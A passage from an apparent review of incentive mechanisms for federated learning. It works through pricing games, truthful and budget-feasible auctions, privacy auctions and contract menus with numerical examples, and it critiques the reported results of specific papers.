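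The percentages in the paper's text do not match its tables. For digits, Luo and colleagues report a saving over uniform prices of 69% in the introduction and 46.5% in the results. The 46.5% matches the row for letters, and the 69% matches no row. For savings in time to reach a target loss, the percentages given for letters match the row for digits. Luo and colleagues appear to have swapped the two datasets in the text.

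The devices did real training, but nobody decided whether to take part. Luo and colleagues drew each client's cost and interest in the model at random and calculated how often a profit-maximizing client would join at each price. The test is therefore evidence that these participation levels produce a good model sooner, but not that people would respond to the prices this way. Because all three schemes use prices, the results also do not help in choosing between prices, auctions and contracts.

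Luo and colleagues also report that clients were better off in total under their prices than under uniform prices, by about 78,000 units in the digits test. Very little of this gain can be money, because the budget was 40 and the clients' combined costs would be only about 800 even if all of them joined every round. Nearly all of it is the value clients place on a better model, and the researchers had set the average weight on that value at 30,000.

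### What the server has to know

To calculate these prices, the server needs to know each client's cost, its interest in the model, its share of the data and the size of its gradients. Luo and colleagues assume the server knows all four. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya consider incomplete information more realistic for federated learning, but harder to design for.

Tailored prices again give clients a reason to exaggerate their costs. Suppose the cheaper client in the two-client example convinces the server that its cost coefficient is also 8. The server then offers each client a price of 3.46 and calculates that each will join about 22% of the rounds. The cheaper client instead joins every round and makes a profit of 2.46, about ten times the 0.25 it would have made otherwise. The server owes about 4.2 in total, nearly three times its budget.

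A Bayesian Stackelberg game relaxes the assumption. The leader knows only how likely each follower type is, and it chooses the move with the best expected result. According to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), these probabilities may be the leader's own beliefs or come from observing a population of followers. A server could, for example, survey a sample of phone owners before setting a price for all of them.

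Suppose the server in the two-client example knows that one client has a cost coefficient of 1 and the other of 8, but not which is which. It has no reason to treat them differently, so its best choice is the uniform price of 1.63. Knowing which client is which would lower the participation term from about 9 to 4.

Finding the best move in a general Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Pricing is often easier. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) covers games in which each follower's payoff depends only on its own type and action and on the leader's move. A client that is paid a fixed price and does not care about the model fits this description. The server can then predict each client's response separately and, if it sets a single price, choose it by comparing the expected results of a list of possible prices.

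*DaringFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian approach to a system in which clients arrive one at a time. The server offers each arriving client a reward for one update, and the client accepts if the reward covers its cost. Clients with more computing power have lower costs. If the server knows how computing power is distributed among clients, it can calculate the chance that the next one will accept a given reward without knowing anything about that client.

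The clients in this system also lack information. They don't know how much bandwidth the server will give them, and their communication costs depend on it. The server therefore sends each client a signal about the bandwidth along with the offer. Xin and colleagues design the signals to encourage useful clients to join, but require that clients' beliefs remain correct on average.

Xin and colleagues want to exclude clients with little computing power because, they say, these clients bias the training. Luo and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. Excluding slow devices is safer when their data is similar to that of fast devices.

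### Learning prices by trial

A server that does not know the distribution of costs can experiment with prices. In the quadratic model, a client's response to one price is enough to reveal its cost, since q = P/(2c) means c = P/(2q). If a client joins a quarter of the rounds at a price of 1, its cost coefficient is 2. The server would have to estimate q from attendance, though, and after 100 rounds the estimate would still typically be off by about four percentage points.

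Often the server learns only whether a client accepted an offer. For this case, Xin and colleagues divide the possible rewards into small steps and keep a record of how often clients at each cut-off in computing power accept. To each acceptance rate they add a bonus of

√(ln N / 2n)

where N is the number of clients and n the number of times the server has tried that cut-off. With 100 clients, the bonus is 0.48 after 10 trials and 0.05 after 1,000. The bonus makes options with few trials look attractive, so the server does not give up on them after a few refusals. This rule is known as an upper confidence bound. Xin and colleagues prove that the resulting cost comes within two steps of the best possible one.

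The researchers compared the full scheme with a version that offered a fixed reward, using four collections of images and 2,000 arrivals. Accuracy was higher with learned rewards on all four, but usually only slightly. It rose from 60.4% to 64.4% on a collection of handwritten characters, and by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three. The gap also depends on how well they chose the fixed reward.

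The server can also use trial and error to pay clients to add less random noise for privacy. *FEDBUD* (2026) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the server sets a payment for each round. In its convergence bound, halving a client's privacy parameter ε, which means more noise, quadruples that client's term. Ideally, the server would pay most for a larger ε where clients mind it least, but it cannot observe how much they mind.

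In *Trade Privacy for Utility* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023), the server and clients learn by trial and error. The server chooses from a list of payments, and each client chooses how much noise to leave out. Both choose at random at first, then gradually shift towards the options with the highest estimated long-run payoff. They shift faster when they are doing worse than their past average policy would. Neither side needs to know the other's costs beforehand. Wang and colleagues report better models at lower payments, but the server and clients must interact many times, and the clients must run the learning software.

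Learning a price can take a long time. Regret is the total profit lost while learning, compared with always using the best fixed price. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an intermediary posts one price to a buyer and another to a seller and observes only whether they trade. In one earlier method it cites, regret after T offers grows in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the average loss per offer takes 16 times as many offers. Later work lowered the exponent to 7/10.

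Experimenting with prices is therefore more practical with phones, where a server may make thousands of offers in a single round, than with a few dozen hospitals. Hospitals also take part repeatedly and may notice that refusing an offer leads to a better one, while phone owners who expect only one offer gain nothing by holding out.

### Leaders that set something other than a price

The leader in a Stackelberg game can also set a total reward for clients to share. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cao, Gao and Huang, 2025) divides the reward in proportion to the amount of data each client uses. Suppose the reward is 9 and two clients have costs of 1 and 2 per unit of data. In equilibrium, the client with the lower cost supplies 2 units and receives 6, while the other supplies 1 unit and receives 3. The server knows its total spending in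 advance, but each client's income now depends on how much data the others use. With three clients whose unit costs are 1, 1 and 3, the equilibrium formula gives a negative amount of data for the third client, which would in practice stay out. To find the best total reward, the server again needs to know every client's unit cost.

Clients in such a game also have to predict one another's choices. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (Yuan and Wang, 2024), a client's chance of selection depends on how its privacy parameter compares with everyone else's. Each client responds to an estimate of the average parameter, so it does not need to know the individual values.

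In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), the server announces a payment and the fraction of old data that clients keep from one round to the next. Clients then decide how much new data to collect. A client that adds 100 examples per round eventually holds about 200 if it keeps half of its data each time, and about 1,000 if it keeps nine tenths. By raising the fraction, the server can have clients train on more data, though the data is older on average.

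Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, use no money at all. Their server sets a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, and each client chooses τ, its number of passes through its own data. The client's payoff is

γ·ω·τ − c·τ²

where ω measures how close the client's model is to the shared one. The best response is τ = γω/(2c), the same as in the pricing game with γω in place of the price. The server benefits from more passes but bears a penalty of tγ² in round t. Because the penalty grows with every round, the server gradually lowers γ.

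For example, with a single client, ω = 0.8 and c = 0.04, γ stays at 1 for the first ten rounds and the client makes 10 passes in each. In round 11, γ falls to 0.4 and the client makes 4 passes. By round 15, the formula gives less than one pass. Javaherian and colleagues intend this schedule to let the strongest contributors lead at first and to even out clients' influence later. Influence is the only reward, so a phone owner who does not care about the model has little reason to take part.

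In tests with non-IID colour photographs, the method reached 56% accuracy, compared with 22% for federated averaging and 40% for the best of the other methods. Accuracy varied much less between clients. However, the clients trained for ten local iterations instead of choosing a number, so the experiment did not test how clients respond to γ. The algorithm also multiplies the size of each client's training steps by γ, and gradually shrinking the steps often improves training by itself.

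Federated averaging's results also look unusually weak. It reached only 35% accuracy on non-IID handwritten digits, whereas Gao and colleagues obtained 95% even when each client held only two of the ten digits. The two experiments divided the data differently, but such a large gap suggests that some of the reported improvement comes from a poor baseline. Javaherian and colleagues add that no single decay factor suits every task, so a server would have to tune it for each new model.

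## Running an auction among clients

A server that posts prices has to know or guess its clients' costs. In a reverse auction it collects bids instead, and the payment rule determines whether clients gain by bidding more than their true costs.

### A truthful auction for three places

Suppose five clients with costs of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 compete for three places. If the server paid each winner its own bid, a client that bid its true cost would make no profit. The client with a cost of 2 would try to guess the highest bid that still wins, which is just under 6 if the others bid their costs.

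The server can remove this incentive by paying each of the three lowest bidders the fourth-lowest bid. If all five bid their costs, the clients with costs of 2, 3 and 5 win and receive 6 each. The server spends 18 on work that costs the clients 10. The clients earn the extra 8, called an information rent, because the server does not know their costs.

No client can gain by bidding anything other than its true cost, whatever the others bid, because a winner's own bid does not affect its payment. The client with a cost of 5 receives 6 whether it bids 1, 5 or 5.90. If it bids more than 6, it loses its place and its profit of 1. The client with a cost of 6 could win by bidding less than 5, but it would then be paid 5, the new fourth-lowest bid, and lose 1.

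### When clients differ in value

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments extend this idea to clients whose work is worth different amounts. The server chooses the group with the highest total value minus bids, and pays each winner

payment to client i = bid of client i + W − W₋ᵢ

where W is that highest total and W₋ᵢ is the highest total the server could reach without client i. In the example above, suppose each place is worth 10 to the server. Then W = 30 − 10 = 20. Without the client whose cost is 2, the server would hire those with costs of 3, 5 and 6, for a total of 16. The payment is 2 + 20 − 16 = 6, as before.

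Suppose there is one place. Client A's data is worth 10 and it bids 4, while client B's is worth 7 and it bids 3. A wins because its surplus, the value of its data minus its bid, is 6 and B's is 4. A is paid its bid plus the difference between the two surpluses, which is 4 + (6 − 4) = 6. If A had bid 5, its surplus would have been 5 and it would still have been paid 5 + (5 − 4) = 6.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe VCG as an auction designed to maximize collective welfare, which is a different goal from saving the server money. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that exact budget balance is generally impossible under VCG, so whoever runs the scheme has to add money. Organisations that train a model for their own use therefore usually cannot finance the payments among themselves. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*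 (2025) proposes a VCG-based auction that the server repeats in every round.

VCG also requires the server to find the best group exactly, which can take too long when many clients differ in both value and cost. A greedy rule, which ranks clients and takes them from the top, is faster. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) cites a theorem by the economist Roger Myerson that gives two conditions for such a rule to be truthful. A winner that lowers its bid must still win, and the server must pay each winner its threshold, the highest bid with which it would have won.

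For example, a server with two places to fill ranks clients by the number of training examples they offer per euro they bid. Client A offers 600 examples for €3, B offers 400 for €4, and C offers 300 for €5. A and B win with 200 and 100 examples per euro, against 60 for C. A would have won with any bid up to €10 and B with any bid up to €6.67, so the server pays them those amounts. Tang, Yu and colleagues, in *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning*, describe FAIR, a scheme that combines greedy selection and Myerson's theorem with a way of averaging models according to their quality.

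Threshold payments make clients truthful about their costs, but not about anything else in the bid. If B falsely claimed to have 800 examples, its threshold would double to €13.33.

The same principle applies when the server can hire a client for part of its work, the case covered by *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Procurement Auctions with Divisible Agents* (2022). The fraction the server buys must not rise with the bid. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, give the payment as

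payment = c·x(c) + ∫ x(z) dz, with z running from c to infinity

where c is the client's bid for all of its work and x(z) is the fraction the server would buy at a bid of z. Suppose the server buys everything at bids up to 3, half at bids between 3 and 5, and nothing above 5. A client that bids its true cost of 2 receives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and makes a profit of 2. If it bid 4, it would do half the work for 2.50 and make only 1.50.

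### Keeping within a budget

The auction for three places pays out 18, which may exceed the server's budget. Even if the server chooses winners whose bids fit the budget, the payments may not fit, because the payments needed to keep bids truthful exceed the bids. In Singer's example, all clients are equally valuable and all are cheap except one, whose cost equals the whole budget. VCG hires all the cheap clients and pays each of them the entire budget.

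Singer proposes a proportional-share rule instead. The server finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest bid is no more than B/k, where B is the budget. The k lowest bidders win, and each receives B/k or the lowest losing bid, whichever is smaller.

With a budget of 12 and the same five clients, the second-lowest bid is 3, below 12/2 = 6, but the third-lowest is 5, above 12/3 = 4, so two clients win. The server pays each of them 5, the smaller of 6 and 5, and spends 10 in total. The client with a cost of 5 could win by bidding 4 or less, but then three clients would receive 4 each and it would lose 1.

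The cap at the next-lowest bid is necessary to stop clients from profiting by bidding below their costs. Suppose three clients had costs of 2, 5 and 5.50, and the server paid the two winners 6 each. The third client could bid 4.90, displace the second and make a profit of 0.50. With the cap, it would receive only 5 and lose 0.50.

A server that knew the original five clients' costs could have hired three of them for 10. With the auction, it spends the same 10 on only two, because the payments must keep bids truthful and stay within the budget. The third client's data may then be missing from the model.

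Singer proves that the rule always hires at least half as many clients as a server that knew all the costs could hire, and that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than half. Suppose two clients have costs of 7 each and the budget is 12. A rule with any guarantee must hire one of them. If that client's cost were 1, it would still win, and its threshold would be at least 7. That would leave at most 5 for the other client, which is too little to hire it, whereas a server that knew both costs could hire both clients for 8.

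When clients have different values, the server ranks them by value per unit of cost and compares each bid with the budget multiplied by the client's share of the total value. For values that add up, Eden and colleagues list the best guarantees so far as a third of the best possible value for a deterministic rule and half for a randomized one. If each client's cost is tiny compared with the budget, as it might be with thousands of phones, a truthful auction can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) shows that no truthful auction can do better in that case.

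When clients' data overlaps, a client adds less value if similar clients have already joined. For this case, Singer's randomized auction guarantees, on average, only about 1/118 of the best possible value, though he notes that a tighter analysis might improve this figure. *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* raises the guarantee to a third in large markets, or to half with a method that can take exponential time. These are worst-case figures, so an auction may do much better in practice.

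An auction offers no useful guarantee when one client is indispensable. Singer compares such a client to a seller with the only corkscrew when everyone else sells wine. The server must hire it at any bid within the budget, so a truthful rule has to pay it the whole budget. A hospital with the only scans of a rare disease may be in this position if the model is useless without them.

The problem is worse if the server needs every member of a group. Suppose it has a budget of 12 and needs two hospitals, each with a cost of 1. If one bid 11 and the other bid 1, the server could still afford both, so it would have to pay each hospital 11 to make truthful bidding optimal, for a total of 22. The convergence bound used earlier to set prices treats every client as indispensable, so a server that tried to minimize it with a budgeted auction would run into this problem.

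Eden and colleagues, who list federated learning among the uses of their work, consider a server that wants to maximize the value of clients' work minus what it pays them. They prove that no truthful auction can guarantee any share of the best result unless the server knows how clients' costs are distributed. With one client, a truthful auction amounts to offering a price that does not depend on the client's bid. If the work is worth 10 to the server and the price is 6, a client with a cost of 7 stays out and the server gains nothing. At a price of 9.99, almost any client would join, but the server would gain only 0.01.

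If the server knows the distribution, posted prices guarantee at least a fifth of the best result within a fixed budget. A server that aims to maximize value minus the clients' costs can guarantee about 29% without knowing the distribution.

### Bidding on quality and price: FMore

The auctions so far take the quality of each client's work as known. In FMore, a scheme for small servers, laptops and sensors, clients include quality in their bids. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *FMore*, have the server run a new auction before every training round:

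1. The server announces a scoring rule, a published formula that ranks bids by the quality offered and the payment asked. The score is s(q) − p, where q lists qualities such as the amount of data, computing power and bandwidth, and p is the payment.
2. Each client decides what quality to offer and what payment to ask, and sends a sealed bid.
3. The server ranks the bids and selects the K clients with the highest scores.
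4. The winners train the model, and each receives the payment it asked for.

The server can define s(q) as the sum of the qualities if one can replace another, or as the smallest quality if a client needs all of them. In one example, a client offers 4,000 examples and a bandwidth of 85 megabits, and asks for a payment of 0.20. On a scale where the lowest permitted offer is 0 and the highest is 1, these qualities are 0.75 and 0.84. The score is half the smaller quality minus the payment, or 0.375 − 0.20 = 0.175. The paper lists such scores as the payments for that round, although the winners had each asked for 0.20.

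FMore pays winners their own bids, so clients ask for more than their costs. Zeng and colleagues calculate how much more using results the economist Yeon-Koo Che published in 1993. A client first chooses the quality that maximizes s(q) minus its own cost. This choice does not depend on the payment, because any other quality with the same score would earn the client less. The client then adds a markup that balances a larger profit against a smaller chance of winning. When all clients bid this way, they are in equilibrium, meaning none can gain by changing only its own bid.

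The markup is easiest to see with one place and a fixed quality. If costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a client with cost θ among N bidders asks for

θ + (10 − θ)/N

In this first-price auction, a client with a cost of 4 asks for 7 when there are two bidders, 4.60 when there are ten and 4.06 when there are a hundred. Competition keeps payments down in such auctions, but each client has to know how many others are bidding and how their costs are distributed. In the truthful auctions above, a client needs to know only its own cost.

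The formula for several winners mistakenly leaves out the number of different groups of rivals that could rank ahead of a client. As a result, it understates the chance of winning and gives bids that are too low. With three bidders, two places and the same range of costs, it gives a bid of 7.00 for a client with a cost of 4, while the correct equilibrium bid is about 7.43.

Zeng and colleagues call FMore incentive compatible, but their proof covers only clients that understate their quality. Clients are unlikely to cheat this way because it lowers their score, whereas overstating their quality raises their score and their chance of being paid. Zeng and colleagues assume that clients deliver what they promise and suggest blacklisting those that don't, which requires a way to check what clients deliver.

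FMore may also choose the same few clients repeatedly. In a variant, the server goes down the ranking and admits each client with a fixed probability until it has filled all K places. This brings in more varied data but slows training. In one test, training with a probability of 0.3 reached only 85% accuracy, a level that training with a probability of 0.9 reached by round 11. The variant did better when each client had very little data.

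### FMore's results

Zeng and colleagues simulated 100 clients with non-IID data and selected 20 in each round. Clients with more examples and more kinds of data scored higher. The table shows how many fewer rounds FMore needed than random selection to reach a given accuracy.

| Task | Target accuracy | Reduction in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 50% |
| Images of clothing | 84% | 42% |
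| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 45% |
| News headlines | 46% | 68% |

Having more bidders helped up to a point. With 100 bidders instead of 50, training on clothing images took 28% fewer rounds to reach 84% accuracy, and payments fell. Selecting more winners per round also shortened training, from 20 rounds with 5 winners to 15 with 25, but it raised payments because clients faced less competition. Going from 30 to 35 winners made little difference.

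The researchers also ran FMore on a cluster of 31 computers, with one more as the server. The score weighted computing power at 0.4 and bandwidth and amount of data at 0.3 each. After 20 rounds, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.9%, which they report as 44.9% higher than with random selection. This is a relative gain, so random selection reached about 41%. The 20 rounds took 1,119 seconds, 38.4% less than with random selection.

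The 44.9% relative gain is hard to reconcile with another result from the same test. Random selection reached 50% accuracy after about 17 rounds, so a 44.9% gain means its accuracy must have dropped to about 41% by round 20. The paper mentions jumps in accuracy under random selection. If it had stayed at 50%, the relative gain would have been about 20%. Time to reach 50% accuracy may be a better comparison. FMore took 428 seconds and random selection took 1,553.

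Even that difference may come from which clients FMore selects rather than from paying them. FMore picks clients with more data and faster machines, while random selection ignores data quality and speed. A server that already knew those qualities could have picked the same clients without an auction. None of the computers could decline to take part, so the test does not show whether payments attract better clients.

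### The numerical example as an auction

In the earlier numerical example, each unit is worth 10 and a client's cost is c·q², where c is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the server now has only one place and scores each bid as 10q − p. In a second-score auction, the bid with the highest score wins. The winner delivers the quantity it offered, and the server raises the winner's payment until the winning score falls to the runner-up's.

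Each client does best by offering 5/c units, the efficient amount found earlier, and asking for exactly its cost. A client with c = 1 then has a score of 25 and a client with c = 2 a score of 12.5. The server's gain is the second-highest score. With two bidders there are three cases:

| Clients' costs | Probability | Units supplied | Payment | Winner's profit | Server's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
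| Both c = 1 | 1/4 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Both c = 2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The expected gain is 15.63. With three bidders, the chance that at least two have c = 1 rises to one half, and the expected gain rises to 18.75. With ten bidders, the gain is 24.87, close to the maximum of 25.

If the server knew every client's c and paid the best one exactly its cost, it would gain 21.88 on average with two clients and 23.44 with three. The auction achieves 71% of that gain with two bidders and 80% with three. The winner always supplies the efficient amount of training, so the shortfall is entirely information rent.

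These figures are for one place, so they are not comparable with the earlier averages per client. At a posted price of 5, a server with two clients and room for both would gain 18.75 in total, more than the 15.63 from auctioning a single place. If the server can use only one client, the auction does better, since posting the same price and keeping only the client that offers more would bring in 10.94.

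With a single bidder there is no second score, so the server has to set a minimum score itself. If it requires at least 12.5, both types accept and the server gains 12.5.

### Collusion and thin competition

Auctions work well when clients know their own costs, those costs are independent of one another, clients do not collude, and enough of them bid. Independence matters most in a first-price auction such as FMore. If electricity prices rise for everyone, clients who rely on old cost data will misjudge their rivals' bids. Truthful auctions avoid this problem but still require each client to know its own cost. A hospital that is unsure of its legal risk might reasonably want to see other hospitals' bids before making its own.

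A single losing client can raise the winners' payments by colluding with them. In the auction for three places, the client with a cost of 6 loses if everyone is honest. If it bid 8.90, it would still lose, but the three winners would receive 8.90 each instead of 6. They would gain 8.70 in total and could pay the losing client out of that. Someone who owned the devices with costs of 5 and 6 could do this alone. FMore explicitly leaves out collusion and clients that bid under false names.

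The clients also have to trust the server. Because the bids are secret, a dishonest server could invent a bid of 5.10 and pay the three winners that amount instead of 6.

There is little competition when there are few clients, as with hospitals or banks. If only three clients bid for three places, there is no fourth bid to set the price. The server can announce a maximum payment in advance, which keeps the auction truthful, but it again has to guess the clients' costs to set that maximum.

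Non-IID data reduces competition even among many clients, because a low bid from one client can't replace another client's unusual data. In one method that Tang and colleagues describe, the server groups clients by how their data is distributed and selects some from each group. This keeps the data varied, but each client then competes mainly within its own group. Ranking all clients by cost alone would keep prices lower but might exclude every client with certain kinds of data.

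Tang and colleagues point out that work on reverse auctions usually assumes a single server. When several servers need the same clients, they may have to bid for them, and the servers can then collude. In the MARL-AFL scheme, each server uses one program to bid and another to set a minimum bid, so that the bidding programs do not settle on extremely low prices.

### Auctions for privacy

Clients can also sell privacy at auction. The unit of sale is usually ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, where a larger ε means less noise and more exposure. In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a reverse auction by Ghosh and Roth and describe a rule that closely resembles Singer's.

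Each client reports v, its cost per unit of ε. If k of n clients win, each sells ε = 1/(n − k), so winners add less noise when the server leaves fewer clients out. The server chooses the largest k for which the k-th lowest cost, v·ε, is at most B/k. Suppose five clients report v as 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the budget B is again 12. The first three win and each sells ε = 0.5, at costs of 1, 1.50 and 2.50. The server pays each winner 3, which is what selling the same ε would cost the fourth client.

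Sun and colleagues propose replacing this rule with MFG-RegretNet, a neural network that takes the bids as input and sets how much privacy to buy and what to pay. Each payment is a learned fraction of the client's bid, so a higher bid could bring a higher payment. During training, the researchers penalize the network whenever a simulated client could gain by misreporting. This makes the auction approximately truthful, whereas VCG and the rule above are truthful by construction.

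With 500 clients, the network also ran about 90 to 100 times as fast as the other auctions, but those took only about 0.15 seconds, which is negligible in a training round that lasts minutes.

Sun and colleagues tested the auctions with 100 clients and a budget of 50 per round. The table shows average payments per round and final accuracy on strongly non-IID handwritten digits and less strongly non-IID photographs. CSRA is an earlier auction for federated learning with privacy noise.

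| Method | Paid to clients | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 8.2 | 85.5% | 36.4% |
| CSRA | 31.8 | 80.2% | 27.4% |
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 84.8% | 36.0% |
| Training without privacy noise | – | 85.7% | 36.7% |

The paper calls payments to clients revenue and counts high payments as a success, but MFG-RegretNet cost the server six times as much as VCG for about the same accuracy. Clients gained most of the difference, with a surplus of about 37 under MFG-RegretNet and 4 under VCG. The paper's ratios of spending to budget do not match these payment totals. The ratio for MFG-RegretNet is 0.84, which would mean payments of 42, still five times those under VCG.

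Training without privacy noise was hardly more accurate than training under VCG or MFG-RegretNet. Because the noise had so little effect on accuracy, this experiment is a poor test of which auction buys privacy most effectively.

Sun and colleagues treat each round as a separate sale, although a client's privacy losses add up across rounds. They estimate that the total loss, ε, could be from about 2 to 100 over 200 rounds. At ε = 10, one person's data can make a result up to 22,000 times as likely, so the upper part of that range offers almost no protection.

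Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, avoid this by selling privacy once for the whole of training. Clients report how much they mind losing privacy. The server then fixes how often it will select each client, how much privacy it will buy and a single payment. It needs to know how these sensitivities are distributed, because it ranks clients by a virtual cost:

virtual cost = c + F(c)/f(c)

where c is the reported cost per unit of ε, F(c) is the share of clients with a cost of c or less, and f(c) is the density of clients at c. The second part accounts for information rent. Buying more from a client with cost c makes it more tempting for every cheaper client to claim the same cost, so the server has to pay them more. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(c)/f(c) equals c, and the virtual cost is 2c.

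In the best solution, the server selects the client with the lowest virtual cost more often than average and most of the others equally often. It excludes clients whose virtual cost is above a threshold, and it may select one client at the threshold less often. Among clients selected equally often, one with eight times the virtual cost of another sells half as much privacy. The server excludes fewer clients as it spends more. In a simulation with 100 clients, it selected from 27 when it spent 1.32 and from 41 when it spent 3.45.

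Xu and colleagues accept a biased model in return for less noise, because on a small budget, buying a tiny ε from every client would let noise overwhelm the updates. In the abstract, they report test accuracy up to 15% higher than with unbiased selection, but in the results section they report a gain of up to 8% over other methods, including unbiased selection. Choosing the 50 or 75 least sensitive clients also beat unbiased selection, by up to 12%, so most of the benefit may come from leaving out the most expensive clients.

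The advantage disappears when the server spends a lot. At a cost of about 590, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4% with JSAM and 77.5% with unbiased selection when clients had similar data. When their data differed most, JSAM reached 50.1% and unbiased selection 48.6%, but on handwritten digits JSAM was slightly behind, at 98.1% compared with 98.4%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. JSAM sometimes did better than a version in which the server knew every client's true sensitivity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the random noise added for privacy.

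## Offering a menu of contracts

A menu of contracts suits a server that knows roughly how costs vary across clients but doesn't know each client's cost. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call contract theory the most common approach when one central server runs the training. An early example, *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2019), used contracts to attract phones with high-quality data.

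### A menu for two types

In the numerical example, a unit of training is worth 10 to the server, q units cost a client c·q², and low-cost clients (c = 1) are as common as high-cost clients (c = 2). A server that knew each client's c would buy 5 units for 25 from each low-cost client and 2.5 units for 12.5 from each high-cost client. A server that doesn't know c cannot get the same result by offering both packages to everyone, because low-cost clients would take the smaller one.

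Let the menu consist of q₁ units for a payment of t₁, meant for low-cost clients, and q₂ units for t₂, meant for high-cost clients. Two conditions determine the payments:

- A high-cost client must not lose by taking part: t₂ ≥ 2q₂².
- A low-cost client must not prefer the other item: t₁ − q₁² ≥ t₂ − q₂².

If both hold, a low-cost client cannot lose either, because it could always take the high-cost client's item and do the work for less than the payment. High-cost clients must also not want the larger item, which is easy to check at the end. The server has no reason to pay more than necessary, so

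t₂ = 2q₂²

t₁ = q₁² + q₂²

The low-cost client gets its cost, q₁², plus an information rent of q₂², the profit it could have made by taking the other item. The server's average gain per client is

½ · (10q₁ − q₁² − q₂²) + ½ · (10q₂ − 2q₂²)

The best q₁ is 5, as before. Raising q₂ adds to the gain from high-cost clients at a rate of 10 − 4q₂, but adds to the rent of low-cost clients at a rate of 2q₂. The best q₂ is 5/3, where the two rates are equal.

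| | Item for c = 1 | Item for c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units supplied | 5 | 1.67 |
| Payment | 27.78 | 5.56 |
| Client's cost | 25 | 5.56 |
| Client's profit | 2.78 | 0 |
| Server's gain | 22.22 | 11.11 |

A high-cost client will not choose the larger item, because supplying 5 units would cost it 50. With this menu, the server gains an average of 16.67 per client, compared with 9.375 at the best posted price and 18.75 if it knew every client's c.

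### Why the high-cost client gets a smaller task

The server buys less from high-cost clients than the efficient 2.5 units. If it bought 2.5, the rent would be 6.25 and the server's average gain only 15.63. A small cut from 2.5 units costs the server almost nothing, because the last bit of training is worth only slightly more than it costs, but the cut lowers the rent of every low-cost client.

The server in effect treats the high-cost client's c as 3 instead of 2. This is a two-type version of the virtual cost that Xu and colleagues used for selling privacy. The size of the cut depends on how common each type is. If nine in ten clients have low costs, the high-cost item shrinks to 0.45 units, because a larger item would raise the rent paid to many clients and bring extra training from only a few. If one in ten has low costs, the item is 2.37 units, close to the efficient amount.

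With non-IID data, the cut can bias the model. Suppose the high-cost clients are small clinics whose patients differ from those of large hospitals. The server then buys little training on the clinics' data. The example ignores this problem because the server values every unit at 10. If it valued rare data more highly, it would make a smaller cut.

Sometimes the server does best by dropping the high-cost item. Suppose taking part also costs every client a fixed 9. A high-cost client could still supply 2.5 units worth 25 at a total cost of 21.5. But the server gains an average of 8 per client if its only offer is to pay 34 for 5 units, compared with 7.67 if it also offers an item that high-cost clients would accept.

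Small errors in the server's cost estimates can change clients' choices. A client with c = 1.05 would make 1.53 from the larger item and 2.64 from the smaller one, so it would supply 1.67 units instead of 5. A client with c = 2.1 would lose money on either item and stay out. The server can guard against such errors by paying a little more than the formulas require. For example, adding just over 1.11 to the payment for the larger item would make the client with c = 1.05 choose it.

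### Menus for many types

With ten types, there are 10 participation conditions and 90 conditions that no type prefers another's item. Designers reduce them in four steps:

1. Order the types by cost.
2. Keep the participation condition only for the type with the highest cost. Every other type could take that type's item and do the work more cheaply.
3. Keep only the conditions between neighbouring types, and require that types with lower costs get tasks at least as large.
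4. Work out the payments, starting with the highest-cost type, then choose the tasks that maximize the server's gain after those payments.

Conditions between neighbouring types are enough because extra work always costs a lower-cost client less. Suppose the extra pay is enough for type 2 to choose its own task over type 3's smaller one. The extra work costs type 1 less than it costs type 2, so type 1 also prefers type 2's item to type 3's. If type 1 likes its own item at least as much as type 2's, it has no reason to take type 3's.

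With quadratic costs, type i's rent is the sum of (cⱼ − cⱼ₋₁)·qⱼ² over all types j with higher costs. Its virtual cost is

cᵢ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) · (probability of a lower-cost type) / (probability of type i)

If the numerical example had a third type with c = 3 and all three types were equally likely, the virtual costs would be 1, 3 and 5, and the best task for each type would be 5 divided by its virtual cost.

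| | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient units | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Units in the menu | 5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Payment | 28.78 | 6.56 | 3 |
| Client's profit | 3.78 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the third type raises the profits of the other two, because each can now also take the item meant for a client with higher costs. If the tasks come out in the wrong order, which can happen when a middle type is rare, the server must give neighbouring types the same item.

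*Blockchain based secure and truthful entity participation scheme* (Liu and Su, 2025) uses the same two kinds of conditions to derive payments for clients with limited energy. Its menu sets a minimum contribution for each payment.

### Private cost and private delay

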